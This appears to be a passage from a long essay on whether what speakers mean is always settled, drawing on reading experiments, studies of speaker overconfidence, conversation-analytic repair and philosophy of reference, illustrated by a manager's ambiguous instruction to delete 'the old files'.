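In the sentence "The maid of the princess who scratched herself in public was terribly humiliated," the grammar allows either woman to have done the scratching. If "maid" is replaced with "son," the choice of "himself" or "herself" shows who did the scratching.

Swets, Desmet and colleagues (2008), in *Underspecification of syntactic ambiguities*, tested 144 students on 36 sets of sentences like these. The students pressed a button to uncover each sentence one word at a time. A third of them answered a question about the scratching after every sentence. Another third always got an easy question, such as "Was anyone humiliated?", and the rest got an easy question only occasionally.

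Students who expected questions about the scratching spent an average of 586 milliseconds on "himself" or "herself", compared with 449 and 472 for the other two groups. The groups with easy questions also read the next phrase faster when the sentence was ambiguous. This makes sense if they hadn't decided who scratched herself, because deciding takes time. Even the careful readers took longer to answer questions about the ambiguous sentences, as if they were making up their minds only then. They chose the princess 58% of the time.

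Other psychologists suggest that readers always pick one woman at once, and that they read an ambiguous sentence faster because nothing later in it contradicts their choice. If so, they should also answer questions about it quickly, since they have already decided. A defender could reply that students who are repeatedly asked the same kind of question start looking for a second reading, which Swets and colleagues concede is reasonable. Logacev argues in a doctoral thesis that Swets and colleagues' evidence is inconclusive, and reports an experiment with Turkish sentences that counts against readers leaving ambiguities open as a strategy. The students may therefore have chosen a reading, but they clearly adjusted how closely they read to what they expected to need.

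Something similar may happen with other kinds of ambiguity. *Semantic Underspecification and Anaphora* (Dwivedi and Goldhawk, 2009) discusses "Every kid climbed a tree", which leaves open whether the kids all climbed the same one. The psychologist Steven Frisson has argued that readers treat words with several related senses similarly. A reader who sees "book" can start with a meaning that covers both the object and the text, and choose between them only if the rest of the sentence requires it.

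A reader of a story about a maid and a princess may not decide which of them scratched herself, just as Tim understood "Every beer is in the bucket" without settling which beers Chet was talking about. But Tim had nothing more to find out, because Chet had no particular set of beers in mind, whereas the story's author presumably knows who scratched herself. Similarly, suppose the manager writes, "Delete the drafts of the reports that are out of date." Her assistant may read this quickly without asking himself whether she means outdated drafts or outdated reports. If she knows which she means, his vague understanding is just a failure to find out.

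### Misreadings that persist

People also come away from sentences with definite beliefs that the words don't support. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger* (2001), Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues studied *garden-path sentences*, which readers first analyze wrongly and have to correct partway through, such as "While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most readers first take "the deer" to be what Bill hunted, then reach "ran" and realize that it needs a subject. Read correctly, the sentence doesn't say what Bill was hunting.

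In one experiment, 36 students read sentences of this kind at their own pace, mixed with 92 others, and answered questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The right answer was always no, and the table gives the percentage who said yes. The missing words are either "the deer" or "the deer that was brown and graceful". Readers hold on to the wrong interpretation for longer when the phrase is longer.

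| Type of sentence | Short phrase | Long phrase |
|---|---|---|
| While Bill hunted … ran into the woods | 28.6% | 43.7% |
| While Bill hunted … paced in the zoo | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant … ran into the woods | 10.7% | 16.3% |

Students who wrongly said yes were fairly confident, with an average rating of about 3.2 out of 4 for the sentences in the top row.

Guessing from general knowledge probably explains some of the answers, since a man who is out hunting near a deer is likely to be hunting that deer. But Christianson and colleagues found in later experiments that the order of the clauses and a comma also affected whether people made the mistake, and neither should matter much to someone who is guessing. They also used verbs such as "dressed", as in "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". This sentence means that Anna dressed herself, so a reader who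 thinks she dressed the baby has contradicted it.

Fernanda Ferreira, a co-author of both studies, developed the theory of *good-enough processing* from results like these. According to *Good enough processing*, a review of twenty years of this research, people analyze a sentence only as much as the task requires, because a full analysis takes a lot of effort and is often unnecessary. The theory also fits her finding that people often misunderstand passive sentences that describe something unlikely, such as "The dog was bitten by the man."

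A failure of memory could also explain the same errors. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* describes newer research, by Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013), which suggests that readers do correct the grammar but fail to suppress their first interpretation, so they still remember Anna dressing the baby. *Online revision process in clause-boundary garden-path sentences* complicates both accounts with evidence that, in some sentences of this kind, readers had not even made "the baby" the subject of "played".

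On the *noisy-channel* account, readers treat the words as a possibly faulty copy of what the writer intended. "The dog was bitten by the man" is a strange thing to want to say, and people do mix up their words, so a reader may reasonably suppose that the dog did the biting. The sentence about Bill could be a careless version of "While Bill hunted the deer, it ran into the woods", which adds only a comma and the word "it". If this account is right, some of the students who said yes were trying harder to work out what the writer meant than those who followed the grammar.

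The *Moses illusion* is harder to excuse in this way. If you ask people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many will say two, although they know the ark was Noah's. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that in the first experiments on this, by Erickson and Mattson, participants gave this sort of answer 52.3% of the time, even though they had been warned that some questions might be distorted. The figure fell to 26.5% when the wrong name came at the start of a sentence that participants had to judge true or false. The warning gave participants less reason to treat "Moses" as a slip of the tongue and correct it, so many of them probably didn't notice the wrong name.

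*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) tested people and language models on the same garden-path sentences to try to separate three possible causes of error. Readers may find it hard to correct their first reading of the grammar, the event they mistakenly infer may be plausible, or a verb like "hunt" may make them assume that something is being hunted. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was right 78% of the time, and stronger models resembled people more closely.

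In each of these experiments, the researchers could count mistakes only because there was a right answer. The sentence about Bill doesn't mean that he hunted the deer, even if readers remember it that way. So these results can show that people often miss a meaning, but not that there was none to find. They do weaken the argument that speakers' meanings must be precise because communication would otherwise break down. If listeners get by with rough interpretations, communication could often succeed even when speakers' intentions are rough too.

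### Speakers who think they have been clear

Speakers catch some ambiguities before they speak. In experiments by Victor Ferreira and colleagues (2005), people described pictures to a listener. When the pictures showed two flying bats of different sizes, speakers almost always specified which one they meant. When they showed a flying bat and a baseball bat, speakers only sometimes avoided saying "the bat". They knew which animal they meant but often failed to notice that its name also fitted the other object.

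It is less clear whether speakers adjust to their listener while planning a sentence. Most researchers think they don't, but the commentary *All P's or mixed vegetables?* points out that most studies of speech production don't involve a real conversation partner. If you listen to someone without nodding or saying "uh-huh", they often become hesitant, which suggests that they monitor you as they speak.

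Speakers are poor at judging how clear they have been. Keysar and Henly, in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one particular meaning, then to estimate whether the listener had understood it. About 80% of the speakers overestimated how often listeners understood them. Someone who says "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", meaning that the man is on the bicycle, may hear a clear pause after "woman" in her own voice that her listener does not hear.

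People who overheard the speakers and knew the intended meaning didn't systematically overestimate how well listeners understood, so knowing the meaning doesn't seem to be enough to explain why speakers did. Keysar suggested to the University of Chicago Chronicle that speakers have an illusion of control, like people who think a lottery ticket is more likely to win if they choose the numbers themselves. Speakers overestimated less when the ambiguity lay in a single word, perhaps because they realized that tone of voice wouldn't help.

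People also overestimate how well they communicate in writing. In research by Kruger and colleagues (2005), people who wrote sarcastic e-mails heard the sarcasm in their heads as they typed and expected it to be obvious. Their readers overestimated how well they had understood.

In *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding*, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested 120 pairs of native Mandarin speakers, who sat back to back. For each of 12 phrases, the speaker in each pair had to convey a meaning that the experimenters had picked at random from four possibilities. "What have you been up to?", for instance, could be a friendly question, a hint that the other person had been unfaithful, or a complaint that they were half an hour late. Then 120 Americans who knew no Chinese listened to recordings of the same speakers, with the phrases and possible meanings translated into English.

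In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?*, Ren, Grant and Keysar (2026) used a similar procedure to test whether knowing some of the words helps people judge how much they have understood. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in every row of the table.

| Listeners | Language they heard | Right | Thought they were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Mandarin speakers (Lau and colleagues) | Mandarin | 44% | 85% |
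| Americans (Lau and colleagues) | Mandarin | 35% | 65% |
| Native Spanish speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 42% | 89% |
| Italians (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 40% | 80% |
| Italians (Ren and colleagues) | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 26% | 54% |
| Native Mandarin speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Northern Jiangsu Chinese | 30% | 83% |
| Native Mandarin speakers (Ren and colleagues) | Spanish | 32% | 77% |

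Italians did better with Spanish than with Chinese, but their confidence rose even more than their accuracy. The Mandarin speakers were no better at the related Chinese dialect than at Spanish, but thought they were. The speakers in the study by Lau and colleagues were overconfident too. They thought the Chinese listeners had understood 70% of their phrases and the Americans 50%.

Asking for a yes or no after each phrase exaggerates the gap. A listener who is 60% sure of every answer, and right 60% of the time, will say yes each time and so seem to overestimate by 40 points. But if this effect explained the whole gap, listeners who said yes would usually have been right, and the Chinese listeners were wrong 54% of the time when they said yes. The illusion therefore seems real. It may be smaller in ordinary conversation, where people can see each other's faces and clear up misunderstandings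 as they go. It may also be worse between people who are close. In another experiment, which Ren and colleagues cite, speakers overestimated their spouses' understanding more than strangers'. An assistant who has worked for the manager for ten years may be at more risk of this than a new one.

These studies provide even less evidence about indeterminacy than those on reading, because the experimenters gave each speaker her meaning on a card. She knew exactly what she was supposed to convey, and the listener either understood it or didn't. The manager is in a similar position with the invoices, which she has decided to keep and may wrongly think she has mentioned. The proposal is different because what she meant about it wasn't settled in advance.

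Lau and colleagues describe a study closer to ordinary life, in which researchers asked hospital interns who were going off duty, and those replacing them, to name the most important information about each patient. For 60% of the patients, the two interns gave different answers, though both thought the handover had gone well. Often the departing intern must have failed to get the message across. But she may sometimes have passed on six facts without ranking them, and ranked them only when a researcher asked. In that case, her colleague didn't miss anything she had meant about their importance.

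### Hearing a word you did not say

Suppose you say "gray" and hear your own voice say "green". According to the standard theory of speech production, you began with a message, turned it into words, and are now checking the result against the message. You should therefore notice the mismatch at once.

Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, argue instead that people often start to speak with only a rough idea of what they want to say, and find out exactly what they are saying partly by listening to themselves. They take this view partly from Dennett and the linguist Per Linell. Dennett proposed that several possible phrasings compete within milliseconds, with no finished message determining which one is spoken. If that is right, a speaker might accept what she hears herself say as what she meant.

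To test this, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers' acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, gave Swedish speakers a Stroop test, in which participants see color names printed in various colors and have to name the color of the letters and ignore the word. Participants heard their own voices through headphones that blocked most of the outside sound of their speech. On four of the 250 words, a hidden experimenter replaced the participant's word with a recording of the same participant saying a different one. Someone who correctly said "grå" (gray) heard "grön" (green), or the reverse. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

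The analysis covers 78 people and 155 of these swaps. Lind and colleagues left out every trial after a participant first noticed a swap, because the participant would then be listening for others. When the recording was well timed, participants noticed 32% of the swaps, and very few were certain about what had happened. When the timing was off, they noticed 55.5%. In all, 91 swaps went unnoticed.

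| What the participant did after an unnoticed swap | Number of trials |
|---|---|
| Reported the word in the recording | 35 |
| Corrected it, as in "gray … no, gray" or "I mean gray" | 15 |
| Reported the word they had really said, but later explained that they were correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Unclear | 14 |

Lind and colleagues count the first 77 of these trials as cases in which people believed they had said the word in the recording. The paper's abstract gives this as 85%, which leaves out the swaps that people noticed. The 77 trials are about half of all 155. The 27 trials in the third row also depend on what people said in an interview after the test.

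Critics put the excluded trials back in and calculated that participants had noticed 73% of the swaps. In *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015), Lind, Hall and colleagues replied that anyone will catch later swaps once they know about the first, and that the rate was 38% if you count only each person's first swap. That reply seems fair. The critics also argued that any voice saying "green" at the right moment might have had the same effect, and that the Stroop test is so demanding that people have little attention left for their own speech. Lind and colleagues accepted that another voice might work if it was plausible enough, but they thought the test made errors unusually easy to notice because people could remember the color on the screen. Both sides may be right about the test, and only an experiment with ordinary speech would show which effect matters more.

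Even if we accept all the numbers, they don't show that the participants lacked a message before they spoke. The participants had a clear task and nearly always chose the correct word. Someone who hears "green" and says "I mean gray" is treating "green" as a slip, which requires some idea of what she should have said. The experiment doesn't show whether she kept that idea from before she spoke or worked it out again from the color she had just seen. It shows more directly that people can be wrong about which *word* they said, and that they partly infer it from what they hear.

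There is separate evidence that speakers have some preview of what they are about to say. The brain's hearing areas respond less strongly to a person's own speech than to a recording of it, so the brain seems to predict the sound. Lind and colleagues accept this but reply that a prediction about sound need not include a settled meaning. They also cite a study of vowel strings in which the effect shrank as the sounds became faster and more complicated, and real sentences are much more complicated than those strings.

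If people partly reconstruct what they said, they may reconstruct what they meant as well. The manager might remember saying "all the old files" when she said only "the old files", and sincerely conclude that she had meant to include the proposal. So if her assistant asks her a week later what she meant, he should be a little wary of her answer. But if she had meant something else, she would be wrong about a fact, just as the participants were wrong about which word they had said.

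Lind and colleagues expect people to accept swapped words even more readily in spontaneous conversation, where there is no correct answer on a screen, but they say they don't know whether the result carries over. Suppose it does, and a woman who says she will call on Tuesday hears herself say "Thursday" and doesn't correct it. She may never have settled on a day, or she may have settled on Tuesday and lost track of it. To tell which, a psychologist would need to know what she planned before she spoke. Asking her beforehand would reveal a plan if she had one, but might lead her to make one if she didn't.

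Researchers could partly get around this by asking many people in different ways. If people in the manager's position mostly keep the proposal when "keep" is listed first and mostly delete it when "delete" is first, many of them probably hadn't decided beforehand. Consistent answers are harder to interpret. If everyone says "keep" regardless of the order, they may have already decided to, or people with their tastes may nearly always decide that way when asked.

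## Is what was meant settled during the conversation?

Asking a speaker what she meant may lead her to decide something she hadn't yet decided. In ordinary conversation a listener often doesn't need to ask, because his reply shows how he took her words, and she can object if he got them wrong. Researchers in *conversation analysis* study this by recording everyday talk, transcribing it down to the pauses and overlaps, and looking at how each turn responds to the one before. If you answer "How are you?" with "Fine", you show that you thought the speaker had finished and that you heard a question, not an invitation to tell a long story.

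Some theorists think replies do more than show how a listener took the speaker. People easily confuse three claims here. A listener's reply, and what the speaker does about it, may be good *evidence* of what she already intended. They may determine what others can hold her *accountable* for. Or they may *create* what she meant, so that there was no complete answer until the two of them had worked it out. If the third claim is true, conversation could fill the gap in the manager's instruction about the old files.

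### Correcting a misunderstanding

*Repair after Next Turn* (Schegloff, 1992) gives an example from a civil defense headquarters. Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer, Zebrach, which ones are closed and which are open. "Most of 'em," he says, and starts pointing. Annie can tell from this that he is answering a question about shelters. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," she says. Zebrach says "Oh!" and is silent for eight seconds. Then he checks that she wants to know about the closed ones and begins a new answer with Broadway.

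This is a *third-position repair*, so called because Annie's correction comes third, after her question and Zebrach's mistaken answer. Such repairs can have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker says something like "no", accepts any apology or excuse the listener has just offered, rejects the misunderstanding, and gives a better version, usually beginning with "I mean". Annie used only the last two. Her correction gave Zebrach a second chance to answer her original question.

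Sometimes the listener catches the mistake. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk, apparently thinking he wants to look up a date. When he asks whether she has one that hangs on the wall, she says, "Oh, you want one."

People deal with most trouble sooner than this. In an early manuscript, Sacks and Schegloff observed that repair most often starts in the turn that contains the problem, less often in the next turn, and least often in the one after that. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,053 repairs started by listeners in 48.5 hours of informal conversation, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The recordings covered 12 languages from five continents, including Argentine Sign Language. People used the same three methods in every language. They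 signaled that something was wrong ("Huh?"), asked about a particular part ("Who?"), or offered a guess for the other person to confirm ("She had a boy?").

Many of these repairs probably had nothing to do with unclear intentions. When there was noise, the estimated probability that a listener would choose something like "Huh?" over a more specific question rose from 39% to 78%, as you would expect if people hadn't heard. The study is excellent evidence that people constantly check their understanding, but it doesn't show how often the speaker had left something unsettled. Repair may also help people less when they write, since *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users often start repairs that nobody completes.

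Annie's correction looks like evidence of a prior intention, because she seems to have been asking about the roads from the start. Another of Schegloff's examples is less clear. Belle is visiting the city where her friend Alice lives, and Alice suggests they have a bite together. Belle says, "Don't prepare anything." Alice agrees and says they'll have whatever there is. Belle replies, "No! I don't mean that," and explains that she will be going out to lunch with someone else, but that a cup of coffee would be fine. She had probably meant to rule out lunch all along, but she may not have thought about coffee until she had to explain herself. People use "I mean" both to report what they meant and to add to it.

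### Settling on a reading together

The psychologist Herbert Clark studied how people agree on what they are talking about. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had pairs of people talk while doing a task together, and described how they repaired, expanded or replaced a description until both accepted it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) later said that the two have to establish that the listener has understood the speaker "as intended". On this account, the speaker has an intention for the listener to recognize.

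In *Using Language* (1996), Clark went further and argued that speaker and listener arrive at a *joint construal*, a shared reading of what the speaker is to be taken to mean, which need not match what the speaker first had in mind. Carassa and Colombetti (2009), in *Joint Meaning*, give the example of Barry, who hopes to take his employee Evelyn to dinner and asks whether she is free tonight. Evelyn says yes and suggests they spend the evening working on a project draft. "Oh, well ... yeah," says Barry, and they agree to meet at the office. Evelyn may have misunderstood him, or she may have seen the invitation coming and avoided it. Either way, they now treat his question as a proposal to work.

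The communication scholar Robert Arundale and the linguist Michael Haugh developed a more general account of speaker meaning as an *interactional achievement*. For Arundale, an interpretation is provisional until later turns make it operative. Haugh emphasizes that people hold speakers accountable for what they are taken to mean. *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning* (Elder and Haugh 2018) combines these ideas in a model that separates what each person privately infers from what each makes public. In one example, Chad is holding his young son's hand when he asks Debbie whether she will be free from 1:30 to 2:30.

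| Stage | What becomes public | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Before Chad speaks | Nothing | How he expects Debbie to take his question |
| Chad asks whether she will be free | He may want to know her plans, or may want her to watch his son | What Debbie thinks he wants |
| Debbie asks if he wants her to watch the boy | She thinks he may be making a request | Whether Chad had this in mind |
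| Chad says yes | They will treat his question as a request | What Debbie now thinks he had in mind at first |

Elder and Haugh take the speaker meaning of Chad's question to be the one he and Debbie end up using. They don't claim to know what he intended when he asked. He may have been working up to a request, or he may simply have accepted a good offer.

Their best example has more turns. Mike is visiting his old music teacher, Mary, and they are eating biscuits. Mary says she hasn't given him a plate, but there is one in the cupboard if he wants one. He says he should be okay. Mary asks, "You alright?" Mike now wonders whether *she* wants a plate, and asks. She begins to say yes, then says that it would be less messy, and he fetches plates for them both. Mary may have wanted two plates from the start, or she may have made a simple offer, noticed the crumbs, and changed her mind. In the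 second case, when she first spoke, neither of them had in mind the interpretation they ended up with.

### Does the conversation create what the speaker meant?

Misunderstandings that speakers let pass are a problem for the claim that conversation creates what people mean. In one of Schegloff's recordings, two sisters, Ann and Betty, are talking on the phone about Ann's husband, Bud. Betty remarks that he "didn't go golfing then". Ann thinks Betty is talking about her, and complains that she can't go boating or play golf for a long time. Betty doesn't correct her. She says "Awww" and then asks, "Bud wasn't playing golf?", as if she were raising it for the first time. If Ann's reply and Betty's sympathy had settled what Betty first meant, then Betty had been talking about Ann, and it is hard to see why she goes straight back to Bud.

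A misunderstanding can also outlast the conversation. During the Vietnam War, a man called a radio show and argued with the host about whether American troops were "there" for the United Nations. They were nearly shouting when the call ended. Several calls later, the man called back with a page number from the *World Almanac*, and the host realized that one of them had been talking about Korea and the other about Vietnam. They apologized to each other. They hadn't shared an understanding of "there" during the first call, but in the second they seem to have discovered what each of them had meant by it.

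Lies about what one meant are also a problem for the claim. Suppose Barry tells a friend the next day that he had only wanted to discuss the draft. He is lying, even though he and Evelyn agreed to treat his question that way. If their agreement had determined what he meant, he would be telling the truth.

Some speakers want to be understood without being held to what they meant. Carassa and Colombetti discuss an example from Steven Pinker and colleagues, in which a driver asks a police officer whether they could "take care of the ticket here". Both know that he is offering a bribe. If the officer is honest, the driver can say that he was asking about paying the fine on the spot. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp argued in 2018 that people who insinuate something do mean it, and intend the listener to see that they do, but refuse to go on record. The driver's denial can protect him even if the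 officer doesn't believe it. So a person can mean something that never goes on record in the conversation.

Elder and Haugh reply that their notion of speaker meaning is public, so Barry's private hopes don't count against it. They accept that a speaker may let a misreading stand because it is too trivial or embarrassing to correct. They also show how people use the difference between public meaning and private intentions. In an example from Haugh, Sirl and Michael, a guest in his home, reach the bathroom door at the same moment. Sirl asks what time Michael is leaving, and Michael asks whether Sirl is in a hurry. "No, no. Just asking," Sirl says, but he keeps standing there. Two seconds later Michael offers to let him go first, and Sirl accepts, so he gets the bathroom without having asked for it.

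This reply deals with the objections, but it weakens the case against Griceans. If speaker meaning is only what a speaker can be held to, Griceans can accept everything Elder and Haugh say about it. They will add that Sirl probably wanted the bathroom first when he asked his question, and that Michael could see this. Deppermann (2018), in *Inferential Practices in Social Interaction*, complains that conversation analysts have largely neglected how much people rely on such inferences.

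A better argument for the interactionists is that speakers often have no definite intention to recover. In one conversation, Chris asks Emma, an acupuncturist, with a soft laugh whether she can fix patellar tendonitis, a knee complaint. He could be curious, asking about his own knee, hoping for treatment, or teasing her because he doubts that acupuncture works. Emma waits 1.7 seconds, says "maybe, yeah", and then asks whether he has it. More than a minute later, he asks for her card. He may not have decided whether he wanted treatment until he heard her answers. Haugh therefore prefers to say that such remarks *prompt* offers, because "hinting" implies that the speaker wanted something from the start. Elder suggests elsewhere that communication can succeed even if the speaker meant no determinate proposition, as long as the listener's interpretation is compatible with the speaker's overall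 goal. Buchanan's example of Chet, who had no exact set of beers in mind, fits this view.

In cases like this, the conversation supplies something that was missing, but it is doubtful that it does so retroactively. If Mary decided that they both needed plates only when she saw the crumbs, then she wanted two plates from that moment on, and her original remark was still only an offer. A defender of the retroactive view could reply that her remark might become a request for two plates when Mike says "okay", just as a goal in the tenth minute of a soccer match becomes the winning goal only when the match ends. Later events can change how we correctly describe an earlier one. But they don't change what the player was trying to do in the tenth minute, and someone who asks what Mary meant usually wants to know what she was trying to do.

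Talbot Taylor and Deborah Cameron also raised a regress objection in 1987: if analysts need the next turn to interpret a remark, they need the turn after that to interpret the next turn, and so on forever. Schegloff answered that speakers get regular opportunities to correct each other. Once those have passed without objection, participants and analysts have good grounds to treat the displayed understanding as accepted, though he admits that the test isn't foolproof. This is a good answer if replies are evidence of what was meant. It helps much less if each remark gets its meaning from the next one, because then Zebrach's "Most of 'em" could not show Annie that he had misunderstood until a later remark had given it a meaning.

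### What speakers commit themselves to

Carassa and Colombetti keep both ideas by giving them different names. *Speaker's meaning* depends only on the speaker's intentions. *Joint meaning* is a commitment that speaker and listener make to each other to treat a remark as, say, an invitation. Suppose Albert wants to go for a walk alone and says "I think I'm going for a walk." Barbara replies that she's sorry but she's too busy. "Pity," says Albert, to be polite. Then Barbara changes her mind and says she will come after all. By saying "Pity", Albert agreed to treat his remark as an invitation, so he can't now tell her that he never invited her without going back on that commitment.

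Carassa and Colombetti borrow the term *joint commitment* from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. When two people are jointly committed, each owes it to the other to do their part, and neither can cancel the arrangement alone. They think Clark's account leaves this out, because he defines commitment to a shared purpose by what the two people believe and are willing to do. On that definition, if Evelyn privately decides at seven o'clock not to work that evening, the shared purpose disappears and she owes Barry nothing, when in fact she ought to call him.

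In 2019 the linguist Bart Geurts proposed that communication consists of sharing commitments. On this view, someone who tells you that the store is open makes a commitment to you to act accordingly, whatever she privately believes. This explains why an insincere promise still binds the person who made it. It also explains what the driver gains from his vague question, since he tries to get his message across without committing himself to it.

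Anthropological evidence suggests that people can hold each other accountable without much discussion of intentions. Alessandro Duranti, who began fieldwork in a Samoan village in the late 1970s, found that speakers in the village council could be held responsible for the consequences of their words, whatever they had intended. Elinor Ochs, who also worked there, reported that adults seldom guessed aloud at what a small child's unclear words meant and usually had the child repeat them. In parts of Papua New Guinea, anthropologists have met people who say that nobody can know what is in another person's heart.

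Duranti used his findings to criticize theories that base all communication on recognizing intentions. The findings are a good reason not to assume that every community cares about "What did you mean?" as much as English-speaking philosophers do. But people who don't discuss each other's intentions in public may still think about them a great deal. Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners offered guesses for the speaker to confirm in all 12 languages they studied. These included Yélî Dnye, spoken on an island in Melanesia, but not Samoan.

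A commitment can be as incomplete as the intention behind it. Suppose the assistant answers the manager's instruction with "Okay, will do." She is now committed to having asked him to delete the old files, and he is committed to deleting them. But neither has said anything that settles whether the half-finished proposal is an old file, so the plan they now share is still partial.

Suppose instead that he asks, "So everything created more than two years ago?" and she says, "Yes, that's fine." Now there is a rule, and it covers the proposal, which her former colleague started four years ago. If he deletes it, she can't fairly say that he ignored her instructions. But she may not have meant "created more than two years ago" when she first wrote to him. She may never have thought of that standard until he suggested it, and might have agreed just as readily to "not opened for six months". An assistant,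 human or AI, can therefore strongly influence what she ends up asking for. She may also have said yes without remembering the proposal, in which case she is accountable for an instruction to delete something she would have wanted to keep.

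## Do public words settle what the speaker's intention leaves open?

If the manager agrees to "everything created more than two years ago", her assistant can hold her to it because those words have a meaning in English, whatever she was thinking. *Conventionalism* is the view that public rules of language fix what an utterance means. If it is true, her original instruction may also have had a definite meaning that either included or excluded the proposal, even though she never decided what to count as old. An intentionalist will answer that the rules of English can't substitute for that decision.

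### Choosing a meaning and intending one

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "There's glory for you!" and tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". He thinks a word means whatever he chooses. Intentionalists seem committed to the same view, and in 1968 Alfred MacKay made this charge against the American philosopher Keith Donnellan. Donnellan had argued that a speaker who says "Smith's murderer is insane" can refer to the person he has in mind, and say something true about him, even if that person didn't kill Smith.

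Donnellan replied that you can't intend to do something by a certain means unless you believe that it could work. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, points out that Humpty knows Alice won't understand him, since he tells her she won't know what he means by "glory" until he explains. So he can't intend to mean "a knock-down argument" by "glory", though he may want to. Donnellan wrote that he could do so himself if he ended his reply to MacKay with "There's glory for you", because his readers had just been reading about Humpty and would understand.

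A few theorists side with Humpty. According to Puolakka, William Irwin holds that if Humpty had the intention, his words meant what he said they meant. Most intentionalists prefer Donnellan's answer, that people's intentions determine what they mean but public language limits what they can mean. The manager couldn't have meant the *largest* files by "the old files", because she had no reason to think her assistant would take it that way. But he could easily have understood either "created years ago" or "unopened for months", so the limit rules out neither.

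Davidson thought that people can communicate with much less help from convention than we suppose. Sheridan's character Mrs. Malaprop says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets, and people understand her. Davidson distinguished a hearer's *prior theory*, how the hearer is prepared to interpret her before she speaks, from his *passing theory*, how he actually interprets this remark. To understand her, the hearer needs a passing theory that matches the one she intends him to use, and neither of them learned it in advance. Davidson concluded that "epitaphs" literally meant epithets on this occasion.

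A conventionalist will say that the word meant what it always means and that Mrs. Malaprop meant something else by it, which seems the more natural description. But both sides agree about what *she* meant, and she had something definite in mind.

### Pointing at the wrong picture

The philosopher David Kaplan described a speaker who points, without turning to look, at the place on his wall where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung. He says that the picture there shows one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. But someone has replaced the portrait with a picture of Spiro Agnew, Richard Nixon's vice president. Kaplan thought the speaker had said something false about Agnew's picture, even though he intended to talk about Carnap's.

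Kaplan still relied on intentions to settle what pointing leaves open. When he points at his son, he is also pointing at the boy's jacket, a button on the jacket, and the dog standing behind him, and his intention determines which of these he refers to. He later held that the speaker's intention fixes what "that" refers to, while the pointing only helps the hearer recognize it. On this view, if a man is watching one dog and his finger happens to be aimed at another, he has referred to the dog he was watching.

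In *Paving the Road to Reference*, Bach defends intentionalism about the portrait case. He argues that the speaker intended to refer both to Carnap's picture and to the picture he was pointing at, but could expect his listeners to go by only the second intention. Bach says something similar about a man who grabs a set of keys and wrongly takes them for his own. The listener can identify the keys only by seeing which ones the man grabbed.

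A purely public rule, such as one on which "that" refers to whatever is most noticeable, doesn't work. *Demonstratives* has an example in which two people trapped in a room with a tiger can still use the word to talk about other things in the room. Jeffrey King, who described the underspecified remark about the surfers, combines the speaker's intention with a public standard. On his rule, a word like "that" refers to an object if the speaker intends it to and if a competent, attentive and reasonable hearer, who knows what the people in the conversation take for granted, would recognize this intention.

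Donnellan's condition concerns what the speaker expects, and King's concerns what a hearer could work out. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives a case where these differ. Sita sees something stuck in a window and takes it for the flying kind of bat. Everyone else can see that it is a baseball or cricket bat. When she says "A bat is stuck in the window," they naturally think she means the sporting kind.

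| What the speaker has in mind | Does the speaker expect listeners to recognize it? | Would a reasonable listener recognize it? |
|---|---|---|
| Humpty: "glory" as a knock-down argument | No | No |
| Donnellan: "glory" as a knock-down argument | Yes | Yes |
| Kaplan's speaker: Carnap's portrait | Yes | No |
| Sita: a flying bat | Yes | No |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call Sita's remark false, though they don't report asking anyone. If so, her intention counts for more than her listeners' reasonable interpretation. With the portrait, the listeners' interpretation seems to count for more. Bach explains the difference well in his reply. Kaplan's speaker also intended to talk about the picture he was pointing at, and his listeners could recognize this second intention, whereas Sita had no intention to talk about sports equipment. King's rule also isn't meant for words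 like "bat", which is two words that sound the same.

King's rule requires the speaker to intend a particular object, so it can't supply one when she hasn't settled on any. King therefore needed a separate account of how people understand "Those guys are good."

### Poems and practical messages

Literary critics have had a similar argument about authors. Wimsatt and Beardsley (1946), in *The Intentional Fallacy*, argue that a poem belongs to the public once its author has written it, because it consists of public language. They prefer evidence from the poem's words to evidence about what the poet had read. They discuss a poem in which John Donne writes that "Moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. One critic, knowing that Donne had read the new astronomy, took this to be about the earth's motion around the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley answer that the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops,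 while Donne's lines describe something violent that people look back on, so he must be writing about an earthquake.

In 1982 Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels took nearly the opposite view. They imagined a wave that leaves what looks like a poem on a beach. If no one intended the marks, they argued, the marks only resemble words. *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* explains that they thought critics were wrong to look for a relation between what a text means and what its author intended, because the two are the same. In a later essay Knapp and Michaels added that we can't even say what counts as the same text without appealing to the author's intention.

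Neither view gives the manager's message a complete meaning. If its meaning is what she intended, it has no meaning on the points where she intended nothing. Wimsatt and Beardsley exempt practical messages from their view, saying that these succeed only if we correctly infer the intention. A critic can enjoy two good readings of a poem, but the assistant has to choose one reading of the message because there is only one folder.

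### How much the rules of language cover

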